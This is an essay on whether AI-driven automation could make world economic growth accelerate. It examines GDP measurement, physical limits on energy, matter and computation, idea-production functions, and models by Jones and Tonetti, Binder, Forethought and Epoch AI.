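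The present figures come nowhere close to that, and treatments that work in worms often do little for people. The evidence for a slowdown under existing kinds of medicine is strong. But like the evidence for the energy ceiling of the year 1100, it can't show whether a different technology would remove the limit. Progress in slowing human ageing would be a better test than another decade of data on average lifespans.

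### What real GDP leaves out

GDP seems better suited to detecting explosive growth because it has no ceiling. But statisticians need prices to add up things as different as surgery and steel, and prices make poor weights when some things become far more plentiful than others.

Statisticians calculate real GDP by adding up spending on final goods and services and removing the effect of price changes. A free service therefore adds little to GDP directly, however much people value it. When readers replaced printed encyclopedias with Wikipedia, the lost sales lowered GDP, even though Wikipedia is much larger and free to use.

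New goods make changes in income hard to measure because they have no price from the year before to compare with. Nathan Rothschild, one of the richest men in the world, died in 1836 of an infection that a cheap course of antibiotics would probably have cured, but antibiotics did not exist yet. DeLong tried to account for such inventions by assuming that ordinary statistics understate the rise in living standards since 1800 by a factor of four. That assumption is why the early incomes in Muehlhauser's chart are well below the $400 a year that Roodman used for 10,000 BCE. So even the best-known long-run income figures can differ several-fold because of one assumption about new goods.

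Even when the list of goods stays the same, measured growth depends on which period's prices are used. Suppose an economy spends $50 on computing and $50 on haircuts. Computing output then rises a hundredfold, its price falls by 99%, and the number and price of haircuts don't change. At the old prices, total output has grown from $100 to $5,050, or about 50-fold. At the new prices, it has grown from $50.50 to $100, so it has roughly doubled. Both answers are correct, and American statisticians take their geometric mean for each pair of neighbouring periods, which gives a tenfold increase here. Morris's index had the same ambiguity when the year used for its scale changed.

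Measured growth can slow while technology advances rapidly. Suppose automated industries make up 10% of spending and grow by 30% a year, while everything else grows by 1%. Total growth is about 3.9%. If automated goods then become so cheap that they make up only 1% of spending, total growth falls to about 1.3%, although the automated industries are still growing by 30%. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) warns that real GDP growth could fall under full automation, even if growth was explosive in every intuitive sense.

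High growth figures therefore deserve more trust than low ones. If careful statisticians measured world GDP growth above 30% a year for several years, it would be hard to deny that something extraordinary was happening. Growth of 3% would be weaker evidence that nothing extraordinary was happening.

People who expect an explosion could also dismiss any disappointing figure as bad measurement. But bad measurement doesn't easily explain away the steady growth of the past century, because a constant error wouldn't make accelerating growth look steady. If statisticians have missed one percentage point of growth every year, true growth at the frontier was nearer 3% than 2%, but still steady. The error could hide an acceleration only if it kept growing. An economy that was doubling its factories and power stations every two years would also use far more electricity and steel, which statisticians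 can count without prices.

### Counting discoveries instead

Counting inventions avoids relying on prices but introduces the judgement of whoever makes the list. For example, Karnofsky used Asimov's chronology as evidence of acceleration, and about 85% of it covers the years since 1500.

Forgetting alone could produce this split. If people had made discoveries at a constant rate for thousands of years, but the share historians include halved with every 180 years of age, about 85% of the entries would fall in the last five centuries, as in Asimov's book. Forgetting probably isn't the whole explanation, because historians would then have to include only one in several thousand discoveries from Aristotle's time. But far less forgetting could make the late twentieth century look twice as inventive as the late nineteenth, and a difference of that size could change whether discovery appears to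 be speeding up or levelling off.

Karnofsky mentions a second dataset, which ranks historical figures by how much space reference works give them. It has more than ten times as many scientific entries after 1500 as before, but it can't correct Asimov's bias, because it draws on the same kind of book. He also argues that the later acceleration of economic growth is evidence that discovery probably accelerated, as one would expect if growth follows discovery with a lag. That reasoning is less encouraging for him when applied to the present, because a century of steady growth at the frontier suggests that discovery stopped accelerating some time ago.

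Epoch AI proposes studying particular technologies instead. A researcher would precisely define a technology, such as a space probe that can copy itself, state how many AI workers there are and what they can do, and then estimate how long they would need to build it. Such engineering forecasts have sometimes worked. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket first reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. Epoch AI admits that it chose its examples because they succeeded. Still, people can check whether a forecast like this was wrong, whereas adding to a list of great discoveries depends mainly on someone's judgment of what belongs there.

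## How far away the physical limits are

Tsiolkovsky could work out that rockets were able to reach space decades before one did, because the laws of motion don't depend on the state of engineering. The same kind of reasoning gives upper limits for an economy, its energy supply and its computers. Most of these limits are far above today's levels, but growth can cover the distance quickly. At a growth rate g, an economy becomes F times larger in

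ln F / ln(1 + g)

years. Because of the logarithm, even a large mistake about a limit changes the date by fairly little. If a limit turned out to be a million times higher than physicists had thought, growth at 2% a year could continue for another 700 years, and growth at 30% a year for another 53.

### Economies per atom

Karnofsky argues that 2% growth can't last another 8,200 years because the galaxy has too few atoms to support it. Growth at that rate would make the economy about 3 × 10^70 times larger. He estimates the number of atoms by taking a high estimate of the Milky Way's mass, 4.5 trillion times that of the Sun, and treating all of it as hydrogen, the lightest element. That gives about 5 × 10^69 atoms, which he rounds up to 10^70. Each atom would then have to support about three economies the size of today's. Nobody could bring in atoms from outside the galaxy in that time, since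 even light would need far longer than 8,200 years to leave it.

This gives his figure of about 80 fast centuries. If growth at today's rate must end within 8,200 years, at most 82 more centuries can grow as fast as ours, unless the economy shrinks in between and makes room for more. Hanson made a similar argument, but he assumed faster growth and counted people instead of economies. As Vinding reports it, if output keeps doubling every 15 years, then in 3,000 years each atom in the galaxy would have to support one person at today's average standard of living.

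Value can increase without using more matter, just as a good novel takes no more paper than a bad one. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky uses a deliberately extravagant example to argue that growth would still run into limits. Suppose the best second of someone's life was worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy was a person who spent a whole year at that level. The total would be about 3 × 10^78 times today's annual output, and 2% annual growth would get there in 9,150 years. After another 1,200 years of growth at that rate, each person's year would have to be 20 billion times better still.

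He thinks a civilization able to create so much value would have to understand very well what people value and how to arrange matter to produce it. With that knowledge, it would probably approach the limit quickly instead of improving by 2% a year for millennia. He doesn't offer this argument as a proof.

The essay *This can go on pt 2 against intuitions about crazy growth* disputes a thought experiment in the same post. Karnofsky suggested that if an experience was worth 10^71 world economies, a risk-neutral person would accept near-certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it. But income is a poor guide to how much better one life is than another. Americans earn more than twice as much as Greeks, yet hardly any Greeks would accept a 50% chance of dying to move to America. The essay adds that our intuitions about atoms are unreliable, since a single hydrogen atom could in theory store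 4 million bits, and that it would be strange for physics to contain a constant for the greatest possible value per atom.

The point about income seems right, and it makes Karnofsky's gamble a bad test. The point about the hydrogen atom helps less, because if value rose in proportion to stored information, going from one bit per atom to 4 million would allow only about 770 more years of growth at 2%. Nor does a limit on value require a new constant of nature. A fixed amount of matter and energy in a fixed space has a finite number of distinguishable states, so for anyone with settled preferences, one of those states is the best. But physics doesn't determine how much better than the present that state would be. The atom argument is therefore good evidence that growth must end, but much weaker evidence that it must end within 8,200 years.

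### Energy and waste heat

Energy is easier to reason about because physicists can measure it without prices. In 2011 the physicist Tom Murphy calculated on his blog, Do the Math, how long energy use could keep growing. American energy use had grown by about 2.9% a year since 1650. He chose a lower rate, 2.3%, because it multiplies energy use by ten every century, and started from world consumption of 12 terawatts (trillion watts).

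| What the world would be using | Years from the start |
|---|---|
| All sunlight on land, with panels 20% efficient | 275 |
| All sunlight on land, with perfect panels | 345 |
| All sunlight on land and sea, with perfect panels | 400 |
| The Sun's entire output | 1,350 |
| The output of 100 billion stars | 2,450 |

Making panels five times as efficient adds only 70 years. Nuclear fusion wouldn't help for long either, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, wherever it comes from. The Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space, and the amount it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature.

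After 200 years at Murphy's rate, people would release 1,200 terawatts, about 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. If all of it came from sources such as fusion, and nothing else about the climate changed, this would warm the surface by about 0.7°C. After 300 years the share would be 10% and the warming about 7°C. After 400 years, people would release as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, and the average surface temperature would be close to 70°C. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, reached a similar conclusion for Earth-like planets. If energy use grew by about 1% a year, such a planet would become uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years of the start of that growth, whether the energy came from its star or from the planet itself.

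Industry could escape the heat by moving into space, but the speed of light would then limit its growth. The volume a civilization can reach grows at most with the cube of the time since it set out. If stars are evenly spread, the energy within reach therefore grows by at most 3/t a year, where t is the number of years of travel. That is 2% a year after 150 years and 0.3% after 1,000. Murphy's last row therefore allows too much growth, since, as Vinding notes, nobody could cross a galaxy 100,000 light years wide in 2,500 years.

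Murphy calls his assumptions "deeply flawed" and says energy use will probably stop growing much earlier if population levels off. American energy use per person is already falling. His calculation is therefore a poor forecast of energy use, but it does show that an economy that grows for another thousand years must eventually get more value from each unit of energy. How far that can go is as uncertain as how much value an atom can provide.

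The dates also depend heavily on the growth rate. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures, and that collecting all the Sun's output would multiply this by a billion.

| Limit | Multiple of today's level | Years at 3% | Years at 30% | Years if doubling annually |
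|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power on Earth | 3,000 | 271 | 31 | 12 |
| The Sun's entire output | 3 trillion | 972 | 110 | 41 |
| One present-day economy per atom in the galaxy | 10^70 | 5,450 | 614 | 233 |

The figure of 3,000 could be several times too high or too low without much changing how long growth could last. On Murphy's numbers, the limit for solar power on Earth is between about 600 and 10,000 times his starting level, depending on whether panels cover the oceans and how efficient they are. At 30% growth a year, solar power would reach the lower limit in 24 years and the higher one in 35.

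The bottom row is unrealistic for fast growth, because nobody could travel more than 233 light years in 233 years. An economy that doubled every year would run short of energy and matter within reach long before the number of atoms in the galaxy limited it.

### Heat and speed in computers

The best-known limit on computing also concerns heat. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann speculated that every logical operation must release a minimum amount of heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that the minimum applies only when a computer destroys information. As Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the basic laws of physics never merge two different states into one, so the information in an erased bit must go either into another part of the computer's memory or into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

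The least heat a computer can release by erasing one bit is

k·T·ln 2,

where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule pays for about 3 × 10^20 erasures. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, destroys information, because an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A NOT gate merely swaps 0 and 1. Anyone can work out its input from its output, so it needn't release any heat.

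In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do any calculation using only operations that can be run backwards. Such a reversible computer could in principle recover the energy it uses for each step, and engineers have built circuits that save energy in this way. But real computers make mistakes, and correcting a mistake means erasing the wrong bit, which takes energy. Landauer's limit therefore caps the energy efficiency of ordinary computers, while the cap for reversible ones depends on how often they make errors.

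Lloyd also derived a limit on speed. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs a minimum time to change into a clearly different state, which allows at most

2E/(πħ)

operations per second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 10^-34 joule-seconds. Splitting the work among many processors doesn't help, because each gets less energy and runs more slowly. Lloyd applied the formula to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If it could use all the energy in its mass, it would perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second on about 2 × 10^31 bits. A laptop at the time he wrote performed about 10^10 operations per second.

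Nobody is likely to build this machine. To use all its energy, it would have to turn its matter into radiation at more than half a billion degrees, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, about the output of the Sun. Lloyd's more useful estimate is for a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. It could perform about 10^40 operations per second, still 10^30 times as many as the old laptop.

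At one doubling every two years, computers would cover those 30 orders of magnitude in about 200 years. Lloyd estimated that reaching the ultimate laptop would take about 250 years. Vinding also cites the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, who calculated that no civilization could keep up this pace for more than 600 years, even by spreading through space at the speed of light. In later talks, Krauss said that we have less than 400 years left.

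### Forethought's estimate for AI

Lloyd's limits describe computers in general. Forethought asked how much further AI could go, measured in effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency. It considered better software, better chips and more chips separately.

The software estimate starts by comparing a brain with an AI model. Forethought assumed that a person's lifetime learning takes about 10^24 FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) and that training GPT-6 would take 10^29. If each operation was equally useful in both, the model would need 100,000 times as much computation as a person, leaving room for at least five orders of magnitude of improvement. Software could also become more efficient than the brain, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution had to work with biological materials. Forethought estimated that better data and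 learning methods could add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

Forethought estimated that chips in early 2025 could perform about 10^13 operations per joule. Engineers might improve this about 200-fold with the present kind of chip. For other kinds, Forethought assumed that one operation on 8-bit numbers erases about 10 bits. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, then allows 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about 3 million times the 2025 figure. Reversible computers might exceed that.

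The estimate for chip production is based on electricity use. Data centres used 1–1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounted for 10–20% of that, so AI used roughly 0.1–0.3%. Forethought supposed that this share could rise a hundredfold. Multiplying that by the 3,000-fold increase available from solar power on Earth gives a factor of 300,000, or a little over five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's output would add another nine orders of magnitude.

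| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 12 |
| Chip technology | 6 | 18 |
| Chip production, using energy on Earth | 5 | 23 |
| Chip production, using all the Sun's energy | 14 instead of 5 | 32 |

Forethought describes this as a rough research note. It leaves out regulation and diminishing returns, which could slow progress long before physics does.

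Several inputs are out of date. GPT-6 was still a future model in March 2025, so the figure of 10^29 came from assuming that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would match the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. OpenAI has since released GPT-6. If training it had taken only 10^27 operations, the software estimate would fall from 12 orders of magnitude to 10. Chips have also become more efficient, and the estimate of AI's share of electricity predates the data centres built in the past two years. If the share were now 1%, it could rise only 10- to 30-fold before reaching Forethought's ceiling. These corrections might remove a few of the 23 orders of magnitude, but most would remain.

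A deeper problem with the software figure is that it isn't based on any law of physics. The gap between a model and a brain depends on how efficiently developers trained the model, so a more wasteful training run would appear to leave more room for progress. The 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond the brain are a judgment about learning methods that nobody has invented. The limit for chips is much firmer, at least for computers that erase information.

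If effective compute grew tenfold every year, it would cover even the full 23 orders of magnitude in only 23 years.

### Ceilings that are already close

Some older technologies have little room left to improve. Vinding quotes Murphy's observation that electric motors, pumps, battery charging and power lines often work at around 90% efficiency. A motor that is 90% efficient can deliver at most 11% more work from the same electricity. Messages already cross the Earth at close to the speed of light. Vinding argues that an economy needs all its tools together, so the ones that have stopped improving will hold back the rest.

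But he chose those machines because they are close to their limits, and many others aren't. When it is 10°C colder outside than inside, a perfect heat pump would deliver about 30 units of heat for each unit of electricity, while real ones deliver about four. Crushing rock is only about 1% efficient, and a typical field turns about 0.1% of the sunlight it receives into food. Even when motors can't become much more efficient, people can build more of them, but that growth needs more energy and materials, so it is still subject to the limits on energy.

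Metals fall in between. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), writes that the best iron and aluminium plants use about twice the energy that thermodynamics requires. Decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. Copper production is much further from its thermodynamic minimum, mostly because miners have to process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal.

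Software has mathematical limits as well as physical ones, and in November 2026 OpenAI published a proof of the exact value of one of the most famous, the limit on how efficiently computers can multiply matrices (square tables of numbers). Computers do this constantly, including whenever they train or run an AI model. The schoolbook method takes about n³ operations for two tables with n rows and columns. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and mathematicians then spent decades lowering the exponent, which had reached 2.371339 when Alman and Li (2026) summarized the field. Mathematicians had proved only that the exponent can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2.

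OpenAI's proof puts the true exponent of matrix multiplication at 9/4, or 2.25. OpenAI first published a proof that the exponent could be as low as 9/4 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). Several mathematicians re-proved this in other ways, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gave an explicit method. On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that no algorithm can do better, along with a version of the result in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. According to the proof, a faster algorithm could be used to compress, over and over, networks that check whether all the words in a list are different, until the networks were smaller than a separate theorem allows, so no faster algorithm can exist.

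Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows each takes 10^12 operations by the schoolbook method and 10^9 with the best possible exponent. An exponent of 2 would have given 10^8. But the constant factors can be huge, and Maier expects no change in practical computing. The lower limit also applies only to exact multiplication of general matrices. Programmers can still approximate, exploit patterns in the numbers, or design AI models that need fewer multiplications. The proof therefore rules out one route to more efficient software but does little to settle whether Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude are achievable.

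The matrix multiplication exponent also shows that trends can be a poor guide to limits. The lowest possible exponent was some way below 2.37, where progress had stalled for decades in what looked like the top of an S-curve, but it was higher than most experts had expected.

### From what physics allows to what people could build

Knowing the limit of what is possible doesn't tell us how long it would take to reach it. In its July 2026 essay, Epoch AI complained that people who expect AI to transform the world within a few years often don't work this out. They argue that automating AI research would soon produce AI systems far better than human experts, then assume that enough of these systems could build near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular machines in a year or two. Epoch AI finds the argument quite plausible but thinks the assumption needs engineering estimates for each technology,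 which almost nobody has made.

Epoch AI answers the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligent machine would invent by starting with a weaker assumption, such as a billion AI systems as good as the best human experts. If these systems could develop a technology within a few years, smarter ones could too. If not, people would at least know which extra abilities they disagreed about.

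Engineers have made estimates of this kind without explicit assumptions about AI. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg combined a 1980s design for a self-copying space probe with a procedure for taking planets apart, and argued that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to colonize the whole reachable universe. But Epoch AI knew of only one public estimate that started from explicit assumptions about AI, Binder's work on energy.

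In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, Binder asks how fast a power system could reproduce itself if robots did all the work. This depends mainly on the energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to produce enough energy to make another like it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days. An economy that relies on such panels can't grow faster than they reproduce. With today's technology, the payback time for solar power is over a year.

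Much of the material in a modern solar panel is there to make it last for decades. An economy that doubled every few months wouldn't need panels to last that long, so Binder designed a system to last one year. Its panel is a thin plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre and is held to the ground with steel staples. It uses perovskites, light-absorbing crystals that can be made into layers half a micrometre thick. Batteries made from iron ore store power for the night.

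Building factories also takes energy, and in a fast-growing economy the factories are too new to have spread that energy over much output. For example, an aluminium smelting cell has to run for about 16 days before it has used as much energy making metal as it took to build the cell. Once Binder includes the factories and the time needed to build them, the doubling times are longer than the payback times.

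| Design | Energy payback (days) | Shortest doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no storage | 1.7 | 9 |
| Power used on site, with storage | 4.3 | 10 |
| Power sent 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 | 23 |
| Power sent 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 | 16 |

Even if transport added twelve days at every stage of the supply chain, the shortest doubling time would stay between about ten days and a month. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also suggests that the world's stock of physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks. Such estimates often rely on comparisons with animals like fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days. Epoch AI considers these comparisons weak evidence by themselves. Binder's calculation is more informative because readers can check each part of it.

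Growth at this speed would soon reach Earth's physical limits. Binder calculates that covering all land with these panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, while the world now uses 18. Growing from 18 to 6,000 terawatts would take only 8.4 doublings, or about four and a half months at 16 days each. Materials would run short sooner. The design would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, though seawater contains more iodine and other designs might avoid caesium. Covering all land would also take about three and a half times the world's known copper resources.

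The design depends on technology that doesn't yet exist at scale. Researchers have shown that the battery's catalyst works for hundreds of hours, but it would have to last a year. Binder allows for decades of engineering advances and assumes abundant robots, so his result is a limit on how fast energy could grow and doesn't predict when that growth would happen. A person who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

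Cheap energy also wouldn't let the rest of the economy double in weeks. In Binder's model of an automated economy using present-day technology, the shortest possible doubling time for the whole economy is about seven months. If energy cost nothing, this would fall only to about five and a half months, because the production of machine tools and steel would then limit growth. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) makes the more cautious claim that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year without further breakthroughs. To grow much faster, it would also need quicker ways to make robots and computer chips, whose long supply chains he finds harder to analyse from basic physics than solar panels.

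## Whether AI could make economic growth accelerate again

In Binder's economy, which doubles every year, machines do all the work, including building more machines. People who expect AI to cause explosive growth usually assume the same, and their argument updates Kremer's feedback loop, which the demographic transition broke. If AI systems could do the work of employees and researchers, a society could again turn output into workers by building chips, power stations and robots. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson describes the restored loop, in which more ideas lead to more output, more output to more AI systems, and more AI systems to more ideas.

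In 2023 the researchers Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for and against this view. According to Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, which summarizes their work, labour is probably the only important input that an economy can't readily expand by spending more. A firm can buy a second tractor, but it adds little without a second driver.

### Ideas are getting harder to find

The strength of the loop depends on how much new technology a given amount of research produces. Economists describe this with an idea production function, which adds one exponent, λ, to the equation in the standard growth models:

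dA/dt = δ·A^φ·R^λ,

where A is technology, R is the amount of research and δ is a constant. If λ is 1, twice as much research at one time produces twice as much progress. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. As before, φ measures how much past discoveries help, and a negative φ means that they leave harder problems behind.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) tried to measure this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They divided US productivity growth by research effort, which they calculated as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. Since the 1930s, effort had risen 23-fold and the growth from each unit of effort had fallen 41-fold. At that pace, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady.

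They also studied particular fields. The last column of the table converts their estimates into φ, with λ set to 1.

| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | −2.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.8 |
| Corn yields, two measures | 1969–2009 | −6.2% and −9.9% | −3.5 and −6.2 |
| Cotton yields, two measures | 1969–2009 | +1.3% and −3.4% | 1.9 and −1.5 |

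Doubling the density of computer chips every two years came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Yet chip research had some of the mildest diminishing returns in the study. Its productivity fell quickly because firms kept adding researchers, which kept chip density growing by about 35% a year.

The figure for the whole economy is less reliable, partly because the spending data include music, books and films. Most of the 41-fold fall comes from the rise in research effort, since growth fell by less than half. The data therefore imply that each further percentage point of growth takes more research, not that researchers make fewer discoveries than they used to.

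### An economy without human workers

Suppose machines do every task, both in production and in research. Output is then

Y = A·K,

where K is the stock of machines, including the computers that run the AI. Twice as many machines now produce twice as much, because the economy no longer runs short of workers. Suppose also that society always spends a share s of output on new machines and a share r on research. If we ignore wear and tear,

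dK/dt = s·A·K and dA/dt = δ·A^φ·(r·A·K)^λ.

With λ at 1 and φ at −2, which is close to the US estimate, the second equation becomes dA/dt = δ·r·K/A. Dividing it by the first gives

dA/dK = (δ·r/s)/A².

In the long run, A³ therefore rises in proportion to K, so A grows as K^(1/3). Substituting that into the first equation makes dK/dt proportional to K^(4/3), which is hyperbolic growth with b equal to 1/3. The growth rate doubles each time the number of machines rises eightfold. The table starts with machines growing by 10% a year.

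| Year | Machines | Technology | Output | Growth rate of machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 15 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 20% |
| 22.5 | 64 | 4 | 256 | 40% |
| 26.25 | 512 | 8 | 4,096 | 80% |
| 30 | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |

More sharply diminishing returns to research would only delay the explosion. With φ at −6, the curve would go to infinity after 70 years instead of 30. Machines that build machines would produce exponential growth even without new ideas, so any technological progress would make growth accelerate. Erdil and Besiroglu also thought it very unlikely that diminishing returns alone would prevent an explosion.

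As in Roodman's model, the prediction of infinite growth depends on treating the loop as instantaneous. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that if each round of improvement takes a fixed time, growth can keep accelerating without reaching infinity at any finite date. A singularity then occurs only if the rounds shorten quickly enough. Factories take time to build, so the version with a fixed delay seems more realistic, but growth could still pass 30% a year.

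The result is different if machines take over only research. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, considered an economy in which machines do all the research but a fixed number of people still produce the goods. Output goes to infinity in finite time if φ is above zero. But with φ at −2, technology in their equations rises by only a fixed amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls. Automating research would therefore not be enough to cause an economic explosion if research everywhere is as hard as the US average suggests. Machines would also have to take over production, or AI research would have to be more like chip research, where φ seems to be positive.

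Davidson also considered a model by the economist Pietro Peretto in which growth stays steady without any lucky coincidence. Faster growth attracts new firms, which spreads research too thinly to speed growth up further. But the model implies that the number of firms must grow faster than the population, and that banning new firms would send output to infinity. Davidson found this implausible, though he thought some similar balancing force might exist.

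### What happens if some tasks stay slow

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and ten of those days go to work that nobody can speed up. If machines do the rest ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days. If they do the rest a hundred times as fast, it takes about 11. Even if they do the rest instantly, the project still takes ten days, so the speed-up cannot exceed tenfold.

In an economy, the effect of slow tasks depends on how easily people can replace them with faster ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even if some tasks are done in infinite amounts. The economist Charles Jones calls the slow tasks "weak links", an idea that comes partly from Kremer's O-ring model, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

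Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculated what would happen if machines became infinitely good at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, while the amount of other work stayed the same. Output would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

The project that can't take less than ten days corresponds to s = 0.9 and σ = 0.5. The next table shows how much the answer depends on σ.

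| σ | Software (2% of GDP) | Cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 90% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.007 times | 1.14 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 10 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 1,000 times |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

With Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 for σ, infinitely productive machines for all cognitive work would raise output by slightly less than 20%. That seems too low an estimate of the full effect, because the formula leaves out any other work that people who used to do cognitive work could take up. If they moved into the remaining jobs and raised the amount of that work by half, output would rise by nearly 80%. Even this large gain would happen only once, and growth would then slow unless machines took over more tasks.

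Weak links may also explain why two centuries of automation have not made growth accelerate. Aghion and colleagues showed that if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth can stay steady even as the share left to people shrinks towards zero. Machine-made goods become cheap, so people spend less of their income on them and more on whatever is still slow to produce. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. It is why farming has become far more productive and a much smaller part of the economy.

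Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. He also notes, in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), that electricity, the combustion engine and the internet did not change the long-run US growth rate.

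This is good evidence against an explosion from a technology that does only part of the work, but weaker evidence about AI that could do everything, because every earlier technology left essential work for people. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether any weak links would remain, and for how long.

A task that only people can do isn't necessarily a bottleneck. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes a stricter test used by the economist Pascual Restrepo. Under this test, a task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when people do ever more of it, or when each extra unit of it becomes ever more valuable. An economy could presumably keep growing without more professional football, but not without more energy.

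*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* treats physical work as the most likely bottleneck. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead emphasizes the cost of having people check what machines produce. Better robots could remove the physical bottleneck, but the checking bottleneck would last until people trusted machines enough to stop checking, which might take longer even if the machines were ready.

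### Jones and Tonetti's two futures

To estimate how fast weak links might disappear, Jones and Tonetti first asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several industries and judge how far machines had taken over each one in various past years. They concluded that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. Improving the machines for tasks that were already automated would have helped much less than automating new tasks.

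Jones and Tonetti call this use of ChatGPT "heroic", and their results depend on it. They estimate that machines became more productive at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If tasks had been automated only half as fast as in ChatGPT's figures, that minimum would fall to 0.1 points.

They then simulated the future with λ at 1 and φ at −2. In their first scenario, machines keep improving as they have across American business. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13% richer than they would be with steady growth. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

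The slow scenario is less reassuring than it looks. Its long-run growth rate is

Φ·n/(1 − Φ),

where n is population growth, which they set at 1% a year, and Φ measures how strongly growth feeds back into itself. They estimate Φ at 0.95, which gives 19% a year, although the economy takes far more than a century to get there. If Φ were 0.90, the rate would be 9%, and at 1 or above growth would explode. Their past data are too rough to distinguish between these values. What the model shows more convincingly is that weak links can make an acceleration very slow, even when nothing prevents it.

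Jones and Tonetti also varied the share of tasks that machines can never do. If that share is 3%, growth in the slow scenario eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, and if machines can do everything, growth explodes. But the two paths look the same for the first 75 years, so we couldn't tell from ordinary growth over the next few decades which one the economy was on.

The first scenario assumes that AI will continue the pattern of earlier automation, which people who expect an explosion deny. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) agrees with much of Jones's approach but expects faster growth than in his fastest scenario, because machines may take over tasks sooner than he assumes. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model in which output can go to infinity despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough.

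### GATE and the $25 trillion problem

In 2025 Epoch AI released GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), a model that combines standard growth economics with estimates of how more computing power lets AI do more tasks. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth could exceed 20% a year when AI had automated only 30% of tasks, and that growth above 30% required AI to automate 50 to 70% of tasks.

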